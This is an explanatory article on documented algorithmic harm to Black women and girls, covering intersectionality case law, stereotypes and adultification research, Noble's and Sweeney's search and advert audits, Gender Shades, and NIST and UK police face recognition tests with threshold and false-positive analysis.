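# Algorithmic harm to Black women and girls: documented stereotyping, erasure and exclusion by AI systems

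## Terms, stereotypes and kinds of harm

Algorithmic harm to Black women and girls comes from software that ranks, recognises, describes or selects people. This includes search engines, face recognition, programs that screen job applicants or patients, language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to produce or score text) and image generators (systems that make pictures from a written description). Researchers, journalists and Black women who use these products have recorded cases of these systems stereotyping Black women, leaving them out or turning them away. Black women fared worst of all the groups compared in some tests, while a different group fared worst in others.

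Much of the vocabulary is older than AI systems and comes from American discrimination law, Black feminist writing and psychology experiments on people.

### Intersectionality and the General Motors case

Intersectionality is the idea that race, gender and other identities can combine into treatment that no single one of them explains. Kimberlé Crenshaw brought the term into legal scholarship in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). She argued that courts, feminists and anti-racist campaigners all considered race and sex discrimination separately, so that "women" in practice meant white women and "Blacks" meant Black men.

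The first case in the article is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. Five Black women sued General Motors under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans discrimination at work. The company had hired no Black women before 1964. During a recession, it laid off its newest workers first, and every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job. The plaintiffs argued that this seniority rule continued the effects of the company's past exclusion of Black women.

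The judge refused to consider race and sex together, because that would give the plaintiffs a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended. He saw no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to prolong, since General Motors had hired women for years before the Act, although those women were white. He dismissed the race complaint and recommended that the plaintiffs join another suit against the company that concerned race alone. Under this approach, an employer that hired white women and Black men could answer both halves of the claim even if it had hired no Black women.

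Crenshaw compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads. Cars from one or several directions may hit a person standing there, and the skid marks do not always show which driver was at fault. Similarly, Black women sometimes face the same discrimination as white women, sometimes the same as Black men, often both at once, and sometimes a kind aimed specifically at Black women. Her theory therefore does not predict that Black women will fare worst in every comparison, and a study in which they do not does not refute it.

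In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, another of Crenshaw's cases, Moore said the company had passed her over for promotion. Over about three years, Black women had held between 0 and 2.2 percent of its first-level supervisory posts, and white men between 70 and 77 percent. The court would not let Moore represent all women because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, which left her with statistics on Black women only. There were too few Black women to prove anything, a difficulty that people who test AI systems also face.

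An appeals court partly affirmed and partly reversed the General Motors ruling in 1977, and by the mid-1990s most courts no longer rejected combined claims outright, according to the legal historian Serena Mayeri in *Intersectionality and Title VII* (2015). The EEOC, the federal employment regulator, also says in its compliance manual, *Section 15 Race and Color Discrimination* (2006), that an employer can break the law by discriminating against Black women even if it treats white women and Black men fairly. But Mayeri cites a 2011 study by Rachel Kahn Best and colleagues in which plaintiffs who claimed discrimination on more than one ground were half as likely to win as other plaintiffs. That gap alone does not prove that judges still reason as the Missouri court did, since plaintiffs may add grounds to a claim because it is weak.

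Mayeri also traces the idea to before the word was coined. In 1964 the lawyer Pauli Murray urged Congress to keep the ban on sex discrimination in the Civil Rights Act, arguing that a Black woman can hardly tell whether an employer has rejected her for her race or for her sex. If the law had banned only racial discrimination, employers could easily have claimed that they rejected her for her sex.

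### Misogynoir and the stereotypes

Bailey and Trudy (2018), in *On misogynoir*, define misogynoir as the anti-Black racist misogyny that Black women experience. The term is narrower than intersectionality, which can describe any mix of identities. Moya Bailey coined it in 2008, and both women had a large part in spreading it. Some writers have since extended the term to all women of colour, but Bailey objects because it is meant for the particular ways in which popular culture portrays Black women as defective.

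Those portrayals have names. The three that Epstein, Blake and González (2017), in *Girlhood Interrupted*, describe go back to slavery in the American South:

- Sapphire is the angry Black woman: loud, aggressive, stubborn and unfeminine.
- Jezebel is hypersexual and seductive, and exploits men's weakness.
- Mammy is self-sacrificing, nurturing and sexless, and lives to look after other people.

The "strong Black woman" stereotype, which is closely related to the Mammy stereotype, depicts a woman who bears any hardship and needs no help. Because it sounds like praise, tests that count insults or score text as positive or negative will miss it. It can still do harm, because people who believe a woman can cope with anything may not offer her pain relief, time off or sympathy.

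To test a language model for the Sapphire stereotype, a researcher might ask it for many short descriptions of people, changing only the stated race and gender, and count how often words like "angry" or "sassy" appear for each group. The difference between groups matters more than the presence of any one word, since fiction includes many angry women of every race.

### Adultification

In this report, adultification is a bias in which adults see Black girls as older, more culpable or more sexually experienced than white girls of the same age, regardless of how the girls behave. Some psychologists instead use the word for children having to grow up fast because of hard circumstances.

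Much of the early experimental work was about boys. *The Essence of Innocence*, a 2014 paper by Goff, Jackson and colleagues, reported four studies. In the first, 123 students at a large public university, most of them white women, were randomly assigned to rate Black children, white children or children of no stated race. They answered seven questions, such as how much children of a given age need protection and how well they can care for themselves, for six age bands from birth to 25. The students rated all children up to the age of nine as equally innocent, but rated Black children from the age of ten upwards as significantly less innocent than the others, according to PsyPost's *Black boys viewed as older, less innocent than whites, research finds*.

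In the studies of age and crime, Goff and colleagues used only boys because boys made up 71 percent of children arrested. Participants read about an offence, looked at a photograph of the suspect and guessed his age. The Daily Beast's *Americans See Innocent Black Kids as Guilty Adults* reports that when the offence was a felony, participants overestimated the age of Black boys by 4.53 years and police officers did so by 4.59 years, which is enough for a boy of thirteen and a half to be taken for eighteen.

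Epstein and colleagues, working with Georgetown Law, adapted the innocence questions for girls. They recruited 325 adults across the United States through an online service; 74 percent were white and 62 percent were women. Participants were randomly assigned the same questionnaire about either Black girls or white girls, and did not know its purpose. The nine items included how much girls need comforting, how independent they are and how much they know about sex. Participants answered on a five-point scale for each of four age bands.

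Respondents saw no significant difference between Black and white girls under five. From age five, they saw Black girls as more adult than white girls, with the widest gaps at ages 5–9 and 10–14 and a smaller one at 15–19. They thought Black girls needed less nurturing, protection, support and comfort, and knew more about sex. The study combined their answers into one score with white girls fixed at zero, so the gaps cannot be converted into years or percentages.

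The study's design has limits that matter for later work. Participants gave opinions about girls in general and made no decisions about real children. They were not asked about boys or about girls of other races, so the result shows a racial difference in how girls are seen but cannot show whether race and gender together have a greater effect than race alone. Comparing the result with the first Goff study does not establish that the bias starts at five for girls and at ten for boys, because the Goff study asked about "children", used a different scale and questioned students.

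Adults sometimes get a girl's actual age wrong. Epstein and colleagues recount the arrest of a 15-year-old Black girl in New York who had used a student travel card valid only for people under 19. The officers did not believe her or her parents, and kept her in handcuffs until her mother arrived with a birth certificate. Georgetown Law's *Research Confirms that Black Girls Feel the Sting of Adultification Bias* describes a later study by the same centre, in which Black women and girls said that adultification routinely affects them. Researchers have since tested AI models for the same bias.

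### Two kinds of harm

Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group or from leaving the group out. Allocative harm comes from denying people something, such as a job, a home, medical care or liberty. Stereotyping and erasure are mostly representational harms, while exclusion is mostly allocative.

An image generator is stereotyping if users ask for "an angry customer" and get a Black woman far more often than chance would explain. A hundred pictures of "a surgeon" with no Black women would be an example of erasure. Exclusion occurs when a landlord's screening program wrongly rejects a Black woman's application and she loses the flat.

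The distinction is useful because the two kinds of harm require different evidence. To show representational harm, a researcher needs the system's outputs and a fair comparison. To show allocative harm, the researcher must establish that a person lost something, which usually requires records from the employer, hospital or police force that ran the system. One fault can cause both harms. If a camera fails to detect a Black student's face, that is erasure, and if the failure prevents her from starting her exam, it is also exclusion.

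### How a system comes to treat groups differently

These harms can arise without anyone writing a rule about Black women, because most of these systems learn from examples. Engineers collect a large set of examples, called training data, and a program adjusts itself until its outputs fit them. If the set contains few photographs of Black women, the program has few examples from which to learn to distinguish one Black woman from another. Adding more data does not always help, because a model trained on a million web pages that sexualise Black women will reproduce that sexualisation.

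Many systems also need labels, the right answers attached to the examples, and these often reflect somebody's judgement. In the 2013–14 school year, Black girls were 15.6 percent of the girls enrolled in American schools and 52 percent of the girls suspended more than once, according to National Women's Law Center figures that Epstein and colleagues reproduce. If a school district trained a program on such records to predict which pupils will misbehave, the program would instead predict whom teachers suspend, including any girls suspended because teachers saw them as older and more defiant than they were. The program could still score well in a test, because the test would only measure how well its predictions matched the records.

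That example is partly a problem of the target, which is what engineers choose to predict. They often cannot measure what they care about, so they pick a stand-in. For example, a hospital that wants to find its sickest patients may predict medical spending instead, because it has the bills. If doctors have spent less on Black women than on other equally ill patients, the program will rate Black women as healthier than they are.

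Most systems produce a score, and somebody then has to set the threshold above which the system reports a match, raises a flag or makes a recommendation. Any threshold will usually lead to two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a flag on someone who should not be flagged, and a false negative is a failure to flag someone who should be. Suppose a bank's program checks 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups for fraud, and 50 in each group are fraudulent.

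| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applications | 950 | 950 |
| Honest but flagged (false positives) | 19 (2%) | 95 (10%) |
| Fraudulent applications | 50 | 50 |
| Fraudulent but missed (false negatives) | 10 (20%) | 10 (20%) |

The program catches fraud equally well in both groups, but it is five times as likely to flag an honest applicant in group B as one in group A. Of the 135 people it flags in group B, 95 (70 percent) are innocent, compared with 19 of 59 (32 percent) in group A. If the bank raised the threshold, it would flag fewer honest people but miss more fraud. Which error is more harmful depends on the use. A false positive in a police face search can lead to the arrest of the wrong woman. In a cancer screen, a false negative is usually worse because a sick woman goes untreated.

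An average can hide all of this. The program makes 29 mistakes per 1,000 applications in group A and 105 in group B. If only one application in twenty comes from group B, the bank can truthfully report that its program is right 96.7 percent of the time. Splitting the results by race and then by sex may not reveal the problem either, because the results for white women and Black men can raise both averages, much as General Motors could point to the white women it had hired. The solution is to measure results for Black women separately, which requires a test that includes enough of them. With 20 Black women in the file, one extra mistake raises their error rate by five percentage points.

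## Search results and adverts: what live systems returned

Some of the earliest evidence of algorithmic harm to Black women came from people who searched public websites and saved the results, which outsiders can do without seeing a company's code or data. The best-known example is a series of Google searches by Safiya Umoja Noble, an information scientist who was then a doctoral student at the University of Illinois.

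### Noble's searches for "black girls"

In *Algorithms of Oppression*, Noble (2018) recalls that a friend suggested in 2009 that she google "black girls". She did so again while looking for things to do with her preteen stepdaughter and the girl's cousins, and got a page full of pornography. She dates this second search to spring 2011 in the book, but to 2010 in her 2013 article for The Root, *Google Equates Black Girls With Sex; Why?* She kept dated screenshots, which are better evidence than the anecdote.

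The main screenshot, from 18 September 2011, shows the first page of results for "black girls". Noble's search did not mention sex, but the top result was a pornographic site. More such sites followed, along with a British rock band of white men called Black Girls. One result in ten, the non-profit Black Girls Rock!, was an organisation for Black girls. The adverts down the right-hand side were sexually explicit. Noble found nothing on the page about Black girls' education or achievements.

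She read the results and the adverts together, much as feminist critics had read pictures of women in magazine advertising. She interpreted them in light of how American media have historically portrayed Black women, including the hypersexual stereotype. She concentrated on the first page of results because few people look further. Her method was close reading, and she says in the book that she uses "only a handful of illustrative searches".

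A screenshot shows that Google returned these results to one computer on one day, but not how many other people got them, who those people were or why the sites ranked so high. Noble (2012), in *What Search Engines Say About Women*, an article for the feminist magazine *Bitch*, notes that a user's location, earlier searches and pornography filter can all change the results. She reports that when her students ran the search in class, using quotation marks and logged out of Gmail, a pornographic site still came first. On her own laptop, a long history of reading Black feminist texts made no difference either. The results are therefore unlikely to be a fluke. But her classes were all in the American Midwest, which she thought might have affected the results, and she did not publish a count of how many searches returned what.

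Noble also recorded the endings that Google's autocomplete suggests as a user types. On 25 January 2013 she captured its suggestions for "why are black women so" and, for comparison, "why are white women so". The cover of her book lists endings for the first phrase, including "angry", "loud", "lazy" and "sassy", but also "attractive" and "confident". The first few closely fit the Sapphire stereotype.

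Google changed its results for "black girls" in early 2012. In a note in *Missed Connections* dated 15 April, Noble (2012) thanked the company for a recent change to its algorithm, after which pornography was no longer the main result. The change came soon after her magazine article, but Google made no official statement about it, according to The Markup (2020), a newsroom that investigates technology companies. When Noble wrote for The Root in 2013, the top result was a non-pornographic site that traded on stereotypes of Black women, and searches for Asian and Latina girls still returned sexualised pages. By July 2020, The Markup's searches for "black girls" returned links to non-profits such as Black Girls Code.

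### Noble's explanation

One cause Noble gives is the way Google ranks pages. Its original method, PageRank, treats a link to a page as a vote for it, an idea that the founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, took from academic citation. But reviewers check a scholarly article before anyone can cite it, while anybody can link to a web page, so a page can rank highly by being popular without being reliable. Businesses also pay for search engine optimisation, in which specialists adjust pages and links to raise them in the rankings. A pornography company can afford this more easily than a girls' charity can. Noble once found Black Girls Rock! high on the first page, while it was running a national campaign for a television special.

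Another cause is that Google depends on advertising, sexual content is profitable, and anyone can buy adverts against the words "black girls". Noble points out that Google's founders, Brin and Page, predicted as graduate students that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over users. She also asks who has the power to change the results. If the majority's links and clicks decide the ranking, Black girls are too few to outweigh the people who want pornography about them.

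Noble states in the book that Google's advertising algorithm also influences the unpaid results, but her evidence doesn't establish this. In The Root, she had written that Google used different algorithms for adverts and results. Her screenshots show explicit material in both the adverts and the results, which would be expected whether advertising shaped the results or two separate systems had learned from the same web pages and users.

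### Sweeney's arrest adverts

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, began looking into search adverts after a search for her own name returned one that read "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" She had no arrest record. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records such as addresses and criminal histories. Searches for three women called Kristen brought up none of its adverts, although its database held arrest records for two of them.

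To find out whether this was a pattern, Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, chose 63 first names, nearly all from two earlier studies of names that parents gave mostly to Black or mostly to white babies. She then collected the full names of 2,184 real people with those first names from web pages about professionals and a site that indexes social media users. Where she could find a photograph, 88 percent of the people with Black-identifying names looked Black and 96 percent of those with white-identifying names looked white. Between 24 September and 23 October 2012, she searched for each full name once on google.com and once on reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's adverts, and cleared the browser's history before each search.

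The searches produced 5,337 adverts. On Reuters, 1,126 were for Instant Checkmate, the only one of the four biggest advertisers to use the word "arrest". The word appeared in 291 of its 488 adverts for Black-identifying names (60 percent) and 308 of its 638 for white-identifying names (48 percent). Sweeney's chi-square test showed that a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand times if race made no difference (χ² = 14.32, one degree of freedom). On google.com, where she also counted adverts that mentioned criminal records, the figures were 335 of 366 (92 percent) for Black-identifying names and 53 of 66 (80 percent) for white-identifying names. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times (χ² = 7.71).

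She also calculated an impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of a good outcome by the better-treated group's rate. With a neutral advert as the good outcome, the ratio was 0.77 on Reuters and 0.40 on google.com. American employment guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but it does not cover adverts.

Sweeney did not report the results by gender, but her counts for each first name can be added up to give them.

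| First names | Reuters: Instant Checkmate adverts with "arrest" | google.com: adverts suggesting a record | google.com: such adverts per 100 names searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men's | 151 of 222 (68%) | 168 of 180 (93%) | 44 |
| Black women's | 140 of 266 (53%) | 167 of 186 (90%) | 37 |
| White men's | 177 of 358 (49%) | 45 of 52 (87%) | 7 |
| White women's | 131 of 280 (47%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 1 |

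On Reuters, Black men fared worst and account for most of the racial gap. The same chi-square test shows no significant difference there between Black women's and white women's names (probability about 0.17). The far worse result for Black women in the last column needs caution because Google.com showed no Instant Checkmate adverts for 16 of the 31 white first names. Sweeney ran some searches by hand and others by software, at different times and from different places, and this may have affected which searches brought up adverts.

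Her design measures how often arrest adverts appeared, which a single screenshot cannot, but it has limits. The test treats every advert as independent, although people who shared a first name tended to get similar ones. "Dustin", a white name, drew arrest adverts 81 percent of the time on Reuters. Results for any one person were also unstable, as only 42 of the 228 names that drew an Instant Checkmate advert on both sites drew the same one. Sweeney did not test whether an employer or landlord saw such an advert and turned somebody down, so the study documents a representational harm and only a risk of an allocative one.

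Sweeney also could not tell who was responsible. Advertisers can give Google several versions of an advert for the same search. Google first shows them equally often, then shows a version more as it attracts more clicks. Instant Checkmate might have supplied the arrest wording more often for Black names, or it might have supplied the same wording for everyone and users clicked on "Arrested?" more often when the name sounded Black. The company told Sweeney that it grouped its adverts by last name, not first name, which would favour the second explanation if true. According to The Markup, Google said that its system did no racial profiling and that advertisers chose their own keywords.

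### Keyword suggestions for advertisers

In July 2020, eight years after Google changed its search results for "black girls", The Markup found that Google's Keyword Planner also associated the phrase with pornography. The tool suggests search terms that advertisers might want to buy adverts against. When The Markup entered "Black girls", the tool returned 435 suggestions. Google's own filter marked 203 of them (47 percent) as "adult ideas", and many of the other 232 would also have led to pornography.

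The reporters tried seven more phrases. "Latina girls", "Asian girls" and the equivalent phrases for boys also returned mostly pornographic suggestions, so the fault was not specific to girls or to Black people. "White girls" and "White boys" returned nothing. This is a clear difference in treatment, but an empty list cannot show what Google's data associated with white girls. Somebody may have already blocked those two phrases and overlooked the rest. Google did not explain the difference. The contrast of 435 to zero was large enough not to need a statistical test, though The Markup checked only one tool over a short period.

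Shortly after the reporters contacted Google, the tool stopped returning suggestions for any phrase that combined a race or ethnicity with "girls" or "boys". A spokesperson called the language offensive and said that the filters had not worked as intended. Blocking these phrases also removes any harmless suggestions that would have helped a business reach Black girls, and companies can block terms unevenly. The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021) reported on a later test in which advertisers could not use "Black Lives Matter" or "Black power" to find videos for their adverts, but could use "White lives matter" and "White power".

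### Whether results only reflect users

The usual defence of a search engine is that it shows people what they and others look for. In 2004, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, complained that a Google search for "Jew" returned antisemitic sites. Google replied with a version of this defence, saying that its technology was neutral and that results depended on how people used it. LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, made a similar argument to The Markup. She said Google was holding up a mirror to the internet, where pornography companies had produced more material for it to find than people writing for young Black women had. She wanted Google to fix the tool and Black-owned businesses to publish more.

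Noble replies that popularity cannot explain why someone who types "black girls", without adding "porn", gets pornography. This is the weaker part of her answer, because a search engine has to infer what a short query means. If most people who typed those two words wanted pornography, a system that ranked results by their clicks would put it first.

Noble's other point, that Google can change its results when it wants to or has to, is harder to answer. Google kept neo-Nazi sites out of its results in France and Germany, where the law required it, and moved pornography off the top of the results for "black girls" in 2012. So even if users created the pattern, the company decided whether to leave it. Noble made the same point in 2016, after a Black teenager in Virginia filmed an image search for "three black teenagers" that returned mugshots, while "three white teenagers" returned wholesome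 pictures. Google described the results as an anomaly outside its control. Noble recalls in Time that she responded, "If Google isn't responsible for its algorithm, then who is?"

Sweeney's account of how adverts compete for clicks also suggests that the system can amplify prejudice rather than mirror it, turning a small prejudice among some users into a large difference in what all users see. If users are slightly more likely to click on "Arrested?" beside a Black name, the system will show that wording more often to everyone, including people who would never have clicked on it.

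### Later audits of search

Researchers have since made this kind of test more systematic, particularly for images. *Identifying Stereotypes in the Online Perception of Physical Attractiveness* (2016) collected the top 50 Google and Bing images for "beautiful woman" and "ugly woman" in up to 42 countries, and used software to estimate the race and age of each face. In the United States and several Hispanic countries, the results stereotyped Black women negatively and white women positively, and were close to neutral about Asian women. Comparing countries improves on one person's screenshots, but the findings depend on how accurately the software estimated race. *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (2021) noted that researchers had studied racial bias in image search even less than gender bias.

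Audits from 2025 and 2026 have mostly improved the method but studied groups other than Black women and girls. *Invisible in Search?* (2025) examined how Google's image search portrays Holocaust victims, collecting 4,381 images through simulated searches from 35 locations, with a clean browser to rule out personalisation. Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2025), in *Campaigning through the lens of Google*, audited searches for candidates in the 2023 Swiss elections. Text searches favoured media sources less for women than for men, and image searches showed women with stereotypically pleasant expressions. Neither study examined race, autocomplete or the AI-written answers that search engines now place above their links. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) cited Sweeney's audit, then 13 years old, as its example of a racial audit of search.

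None of these recent studies repeats Noble's search, so they don't show what Google returns for "black girls" in 2026. A good replication would search for the phrase many times from many places, alongside "white girls" and "black boys", and have several people classify the results without knowing which phrase produced them. Testing AI-written answers would require even more searches, because the wording can change each time somebody asks.

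## Face and speech recognition: error rates on labelled data

Face and speech recognition are easier to assess than search results. A search for "black girls" has no single right answer, so Noble and later auditors had to judge Google's results for themselves. To test face or speech recognition, a researcher collects photographs or recordings for which the right answers are already known, runs the system on them and counts the mistakes for each subgroup, meaning people who share two or more identities, such as Black women. The main weakness of this method is that test photographs are often clearer than those the system processes in actual use.

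People use "face recognition" loosely for three tasks:

- In gender classification, a program looks at one photograph and guesses whether it shows a man or a woman. It does not identify anybody.
- In verification, a program compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. A false match lets a stranger in, and a missed match locks the owner out.
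- In a database search, a program compares one photograph with thousands or millions of others and returns the closest. Police do this with pictures from security cameras.

A program that guesses gender badly may match faces well, and the reverse is also possible. Much of the argument over the best-known study in this field was about this distinction.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested gender classification products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent and 86.2 percent of two photograph sets commonly used at the time, so a product could score well on those sets while misclassifying darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

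The researchers labelled skin with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. A dermatologist decided the final labels. The researchers counted the three lightest of the six types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". About 270 of the portraits showed darker-skinned women.

| Share of faces given the wrong gender | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
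| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The Face++ results most closely match what Crenshaw described in the General Motors case. Among men, the error rate was slightly lower for those with darker skin. Among lighter-skinned people, it was about five percentage points higher for women than for men. Adding these two differences to the rate for lighter-skinned men would predict an error rate of about 6 percent for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 34.5 percent.

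To check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa's parliament, whose members have a wide range of skin types, and found the same pattern. The study grouped people by skin type rather than race, so it cannot give an error rate for Black women as such. Its subjects were adults posing for official portraits, and the products offered only two genders. It also did not test whether any company's software could tell one Black woman from another.

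### The re-test and Amazon's objections

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same portraits through newer versions of the three products. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent at Microsoft, 4.1 percent at Face++ and 17.0 percent at IBM. They also tested products from two companies not in the first study. Amazon's misgendered 31.4 percent of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's misgendered 22.5 percent.

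Raji and Buolamwini suggested that publicly naming the three original companies had pushed them to improve. The timing is consistent with this, as is the poor performance of Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos a year earlier, so they may have been improving too. The three original companies also knew by then which portraits an auditor would use, so their products may have improved more on those 1,270 photographs than on faces in general.

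Amazon objected that the study had tested gender classification, which it called a different technology from face matching, so the result could not be used to judge its police product. It also said that the researchers had used an outdated version, and that its own tests of a newer one had found no significant difference between ethnic groups. Buolamwini replied that the study had tested what Amazon was selling at the time, and that a company with one biased face product had reason to check its others. Amazon had not submitted its face-matching software to the US government's public tests.

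Amazon was right to distinguish between the tasks, but the study had not claimed to measure matching. Amazon's complaint that the study tested an older version does not help customers who had been using that version. The dispute lacked a large test of matching.

### The American government's tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets measurement standards in the United States, published a study of face recognition algorithms in December 2019. Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. The photographs came from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

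In verification, false matches varied between groups far more than missed matches did. Many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some groups as for others. False match rates were generally higher for women than for men. In photographs from immigration files, they were higher for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia than for people from Eastern Europe. In American mugshots, Native Americans had the highest rates, followed by Black and Asian people. Some algorithms built in China did not have the usual gap between East Asian and white faces, which suggests the mix of faces in the training data matters.

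In database searches, the highest false positive rates were for Black women. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups, so the gap is not inevitable. According to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics*, NIST also urged caution about earlier studies, including Buolamwini's, and found much better accuracy than they had.

More recent figures show that the problem has persisted despite large gains in accuracy. In March 2025, the leading system's false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software, attributes this figure to the Federation of American Scientists. The ratio compares two extreme groups and combines differences of age, sex and region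 of birth. It also doesn't show how often false positives occur in either group, since 358 times a very small rate can still be small.

### The British police database

The most detailed public results for Black women in police searches come from Britain. Police there can compare a picture of an unknown person with about 19 million photographs taken in police custody and held in the Police National Database. Forces run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) of the test results from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales.

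The Home Office commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, and published the results on 4 December 2025. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated version 5.5 of Cognitec's search software, which the police were using. Cognitec released that version in 2020 and has updated the software several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

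The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, including 60 Black women and 51 Black men, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. Each person appeared in about ten pictures, some posed like custody photographs and others taken outdoors or as selfies. The test database held about 180,000 real custody images, divided equally among Asian, Black and white women and men.

The laboratory ran two kinds of search:

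- In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. The right result was to find it.
- In 3,914 searches, the laboratory had taken the volunteer's own photograph out of the database. The right result was to return nobody.

The false positive identification rate is the share of searches in the second group that still returned someone. It depends on the threshold, here a minimum similarity score. Without a threshold, the software lists the closest faces. On these photographs, it put the right person at the top in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people who were in the database, but it had trouble with searches for people who were not.

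| False positive identification rate at threshold: | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
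| *People in the database whom the software found* | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At 0.80, the rate was 0.04 percent for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The figure for Black people is close to the one for Asian people, but it averages very different rates for men and women. In 1,000 searches for Black men who are not in the database, there would be about 4 false alarms, compared with about 99 in the same number of searches for Black women.

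The gap between Black women and Black men is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but its size is uncertain because only 60 Black women took part. The laboratory's standard error of 2.6 percentage points implies a true rate of about 5 to 15 percent for similar women and photographs. Reports that Black women had almost 100 times as many false positives as white women come from dividing 9.9 percent by 0.1 percent, and the second figure is too small to give a reliable ratio. At a threshold of 0.75, Black women's rate was 12 times that of white women, although the gap in percentage points was more than three times as wide.

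Black women did not fare worst on every measure. At a threshold of 0.90, which produced no false positives, the software found 90.1 percent of the Black women in the database and 83.0 percent of the Black men, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. A missed match usually does not harm the person in the picture, though it may let an offender go unidentified.

The National Physical Laboratory also broke the results down by age. At 0.80, the rate was 3.3 percent for people aged 12 to 20 and 0.1 percent for those over 41. The laboratory did not combine age with race and sex, so the test gives no figure for Black girls.

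### Who ends up on the list

A false positive directly affects the person whose custody photograph looks like the unknown woman in the security camera picture, because that person may become a suspect. The two are usually of the same race and sex.

How much this matters depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated which groups the people wrongly returned as the top match would belong to at a threshold of 0.70. If the police searched equally often for all six groups, 37 percent of these people would be Black women and 4 percent white men. If searches followed the pattern of arrests, 9 percent would be Black women, 16 percent Black men and 29 percent white men. Black women accounted for about 1 percent of arrests among the six groups in the laboratory's data, so their share of these false matches would still be about nine times their share of searches.

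The number of false leads also depends on how many of the people sought are in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women at 0.80, and 100 of these women are in the database. The software would find 99 of them and return a stranger in about 89 of the other 900 searches, so nearly half of the leads would be wrong. Under the same assumptions for Black men, it would find 99 and return a stranger about 4 times.

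### How the threshold drives the gap

Face recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and applies the same threshold to every pair. If it gives pairs of unrelated Black women higher scores than pairs of unrelated white men, more pairs of Black women will exceed the threshold and be falsely matched. Raising the threshold removes false matches for everyone, but most of those removed will be Black women's, because they had the most to begin with.

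In the test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut false alarms for Black women from 99 to 12 per 1,000 searches. The share of people in the database whom the software found fell only slightly, from 99.0 to 97.4 percent.

Earlier tests of a different product, made by the Japanese company NEC, had already linked bias to the threshold. Tony Mansfield, a scientist at the laboratory, told members of Parliament in 2023 that the live version began to show bias against Black people at low thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*. He did not think the police used it at those settings. For searches of stored photographs, the tests found no difference between groups, according to the police summary in *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*.

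Each face recognition product scores matches on its own scale, so the same threshold can mean different things in different products. Some police forces run live cameras at a threshold of 0.6, and POST, Parliament's science research office, reports that 10 of the London force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were wrong. That figure cannot show whether a threshold of 0.6 would be safe in Cognitec's software, or whether the live cameras treat Black women fairly.

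### The dispute over the setting

The laboratory's results do not identify the threshold that police use. The journalists Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, refused to disclose it to them.

The Home Office said that, at the police setting, the software returned the right person in over 99 percent of searches where that person was in the database. In the laboratory's results, the figure was 97.4 percent at a threshold of 0.85, 99.0 percent at 0.80 and higher below that. If the Home Office was quoting the same results, the police threshold was about 0.80 or lower, and the false positive rate for Black women was about 10 percent or more. This is an inference, and the Home Office has described the problem more mildly, as arising "in a limited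 set of circumstances".

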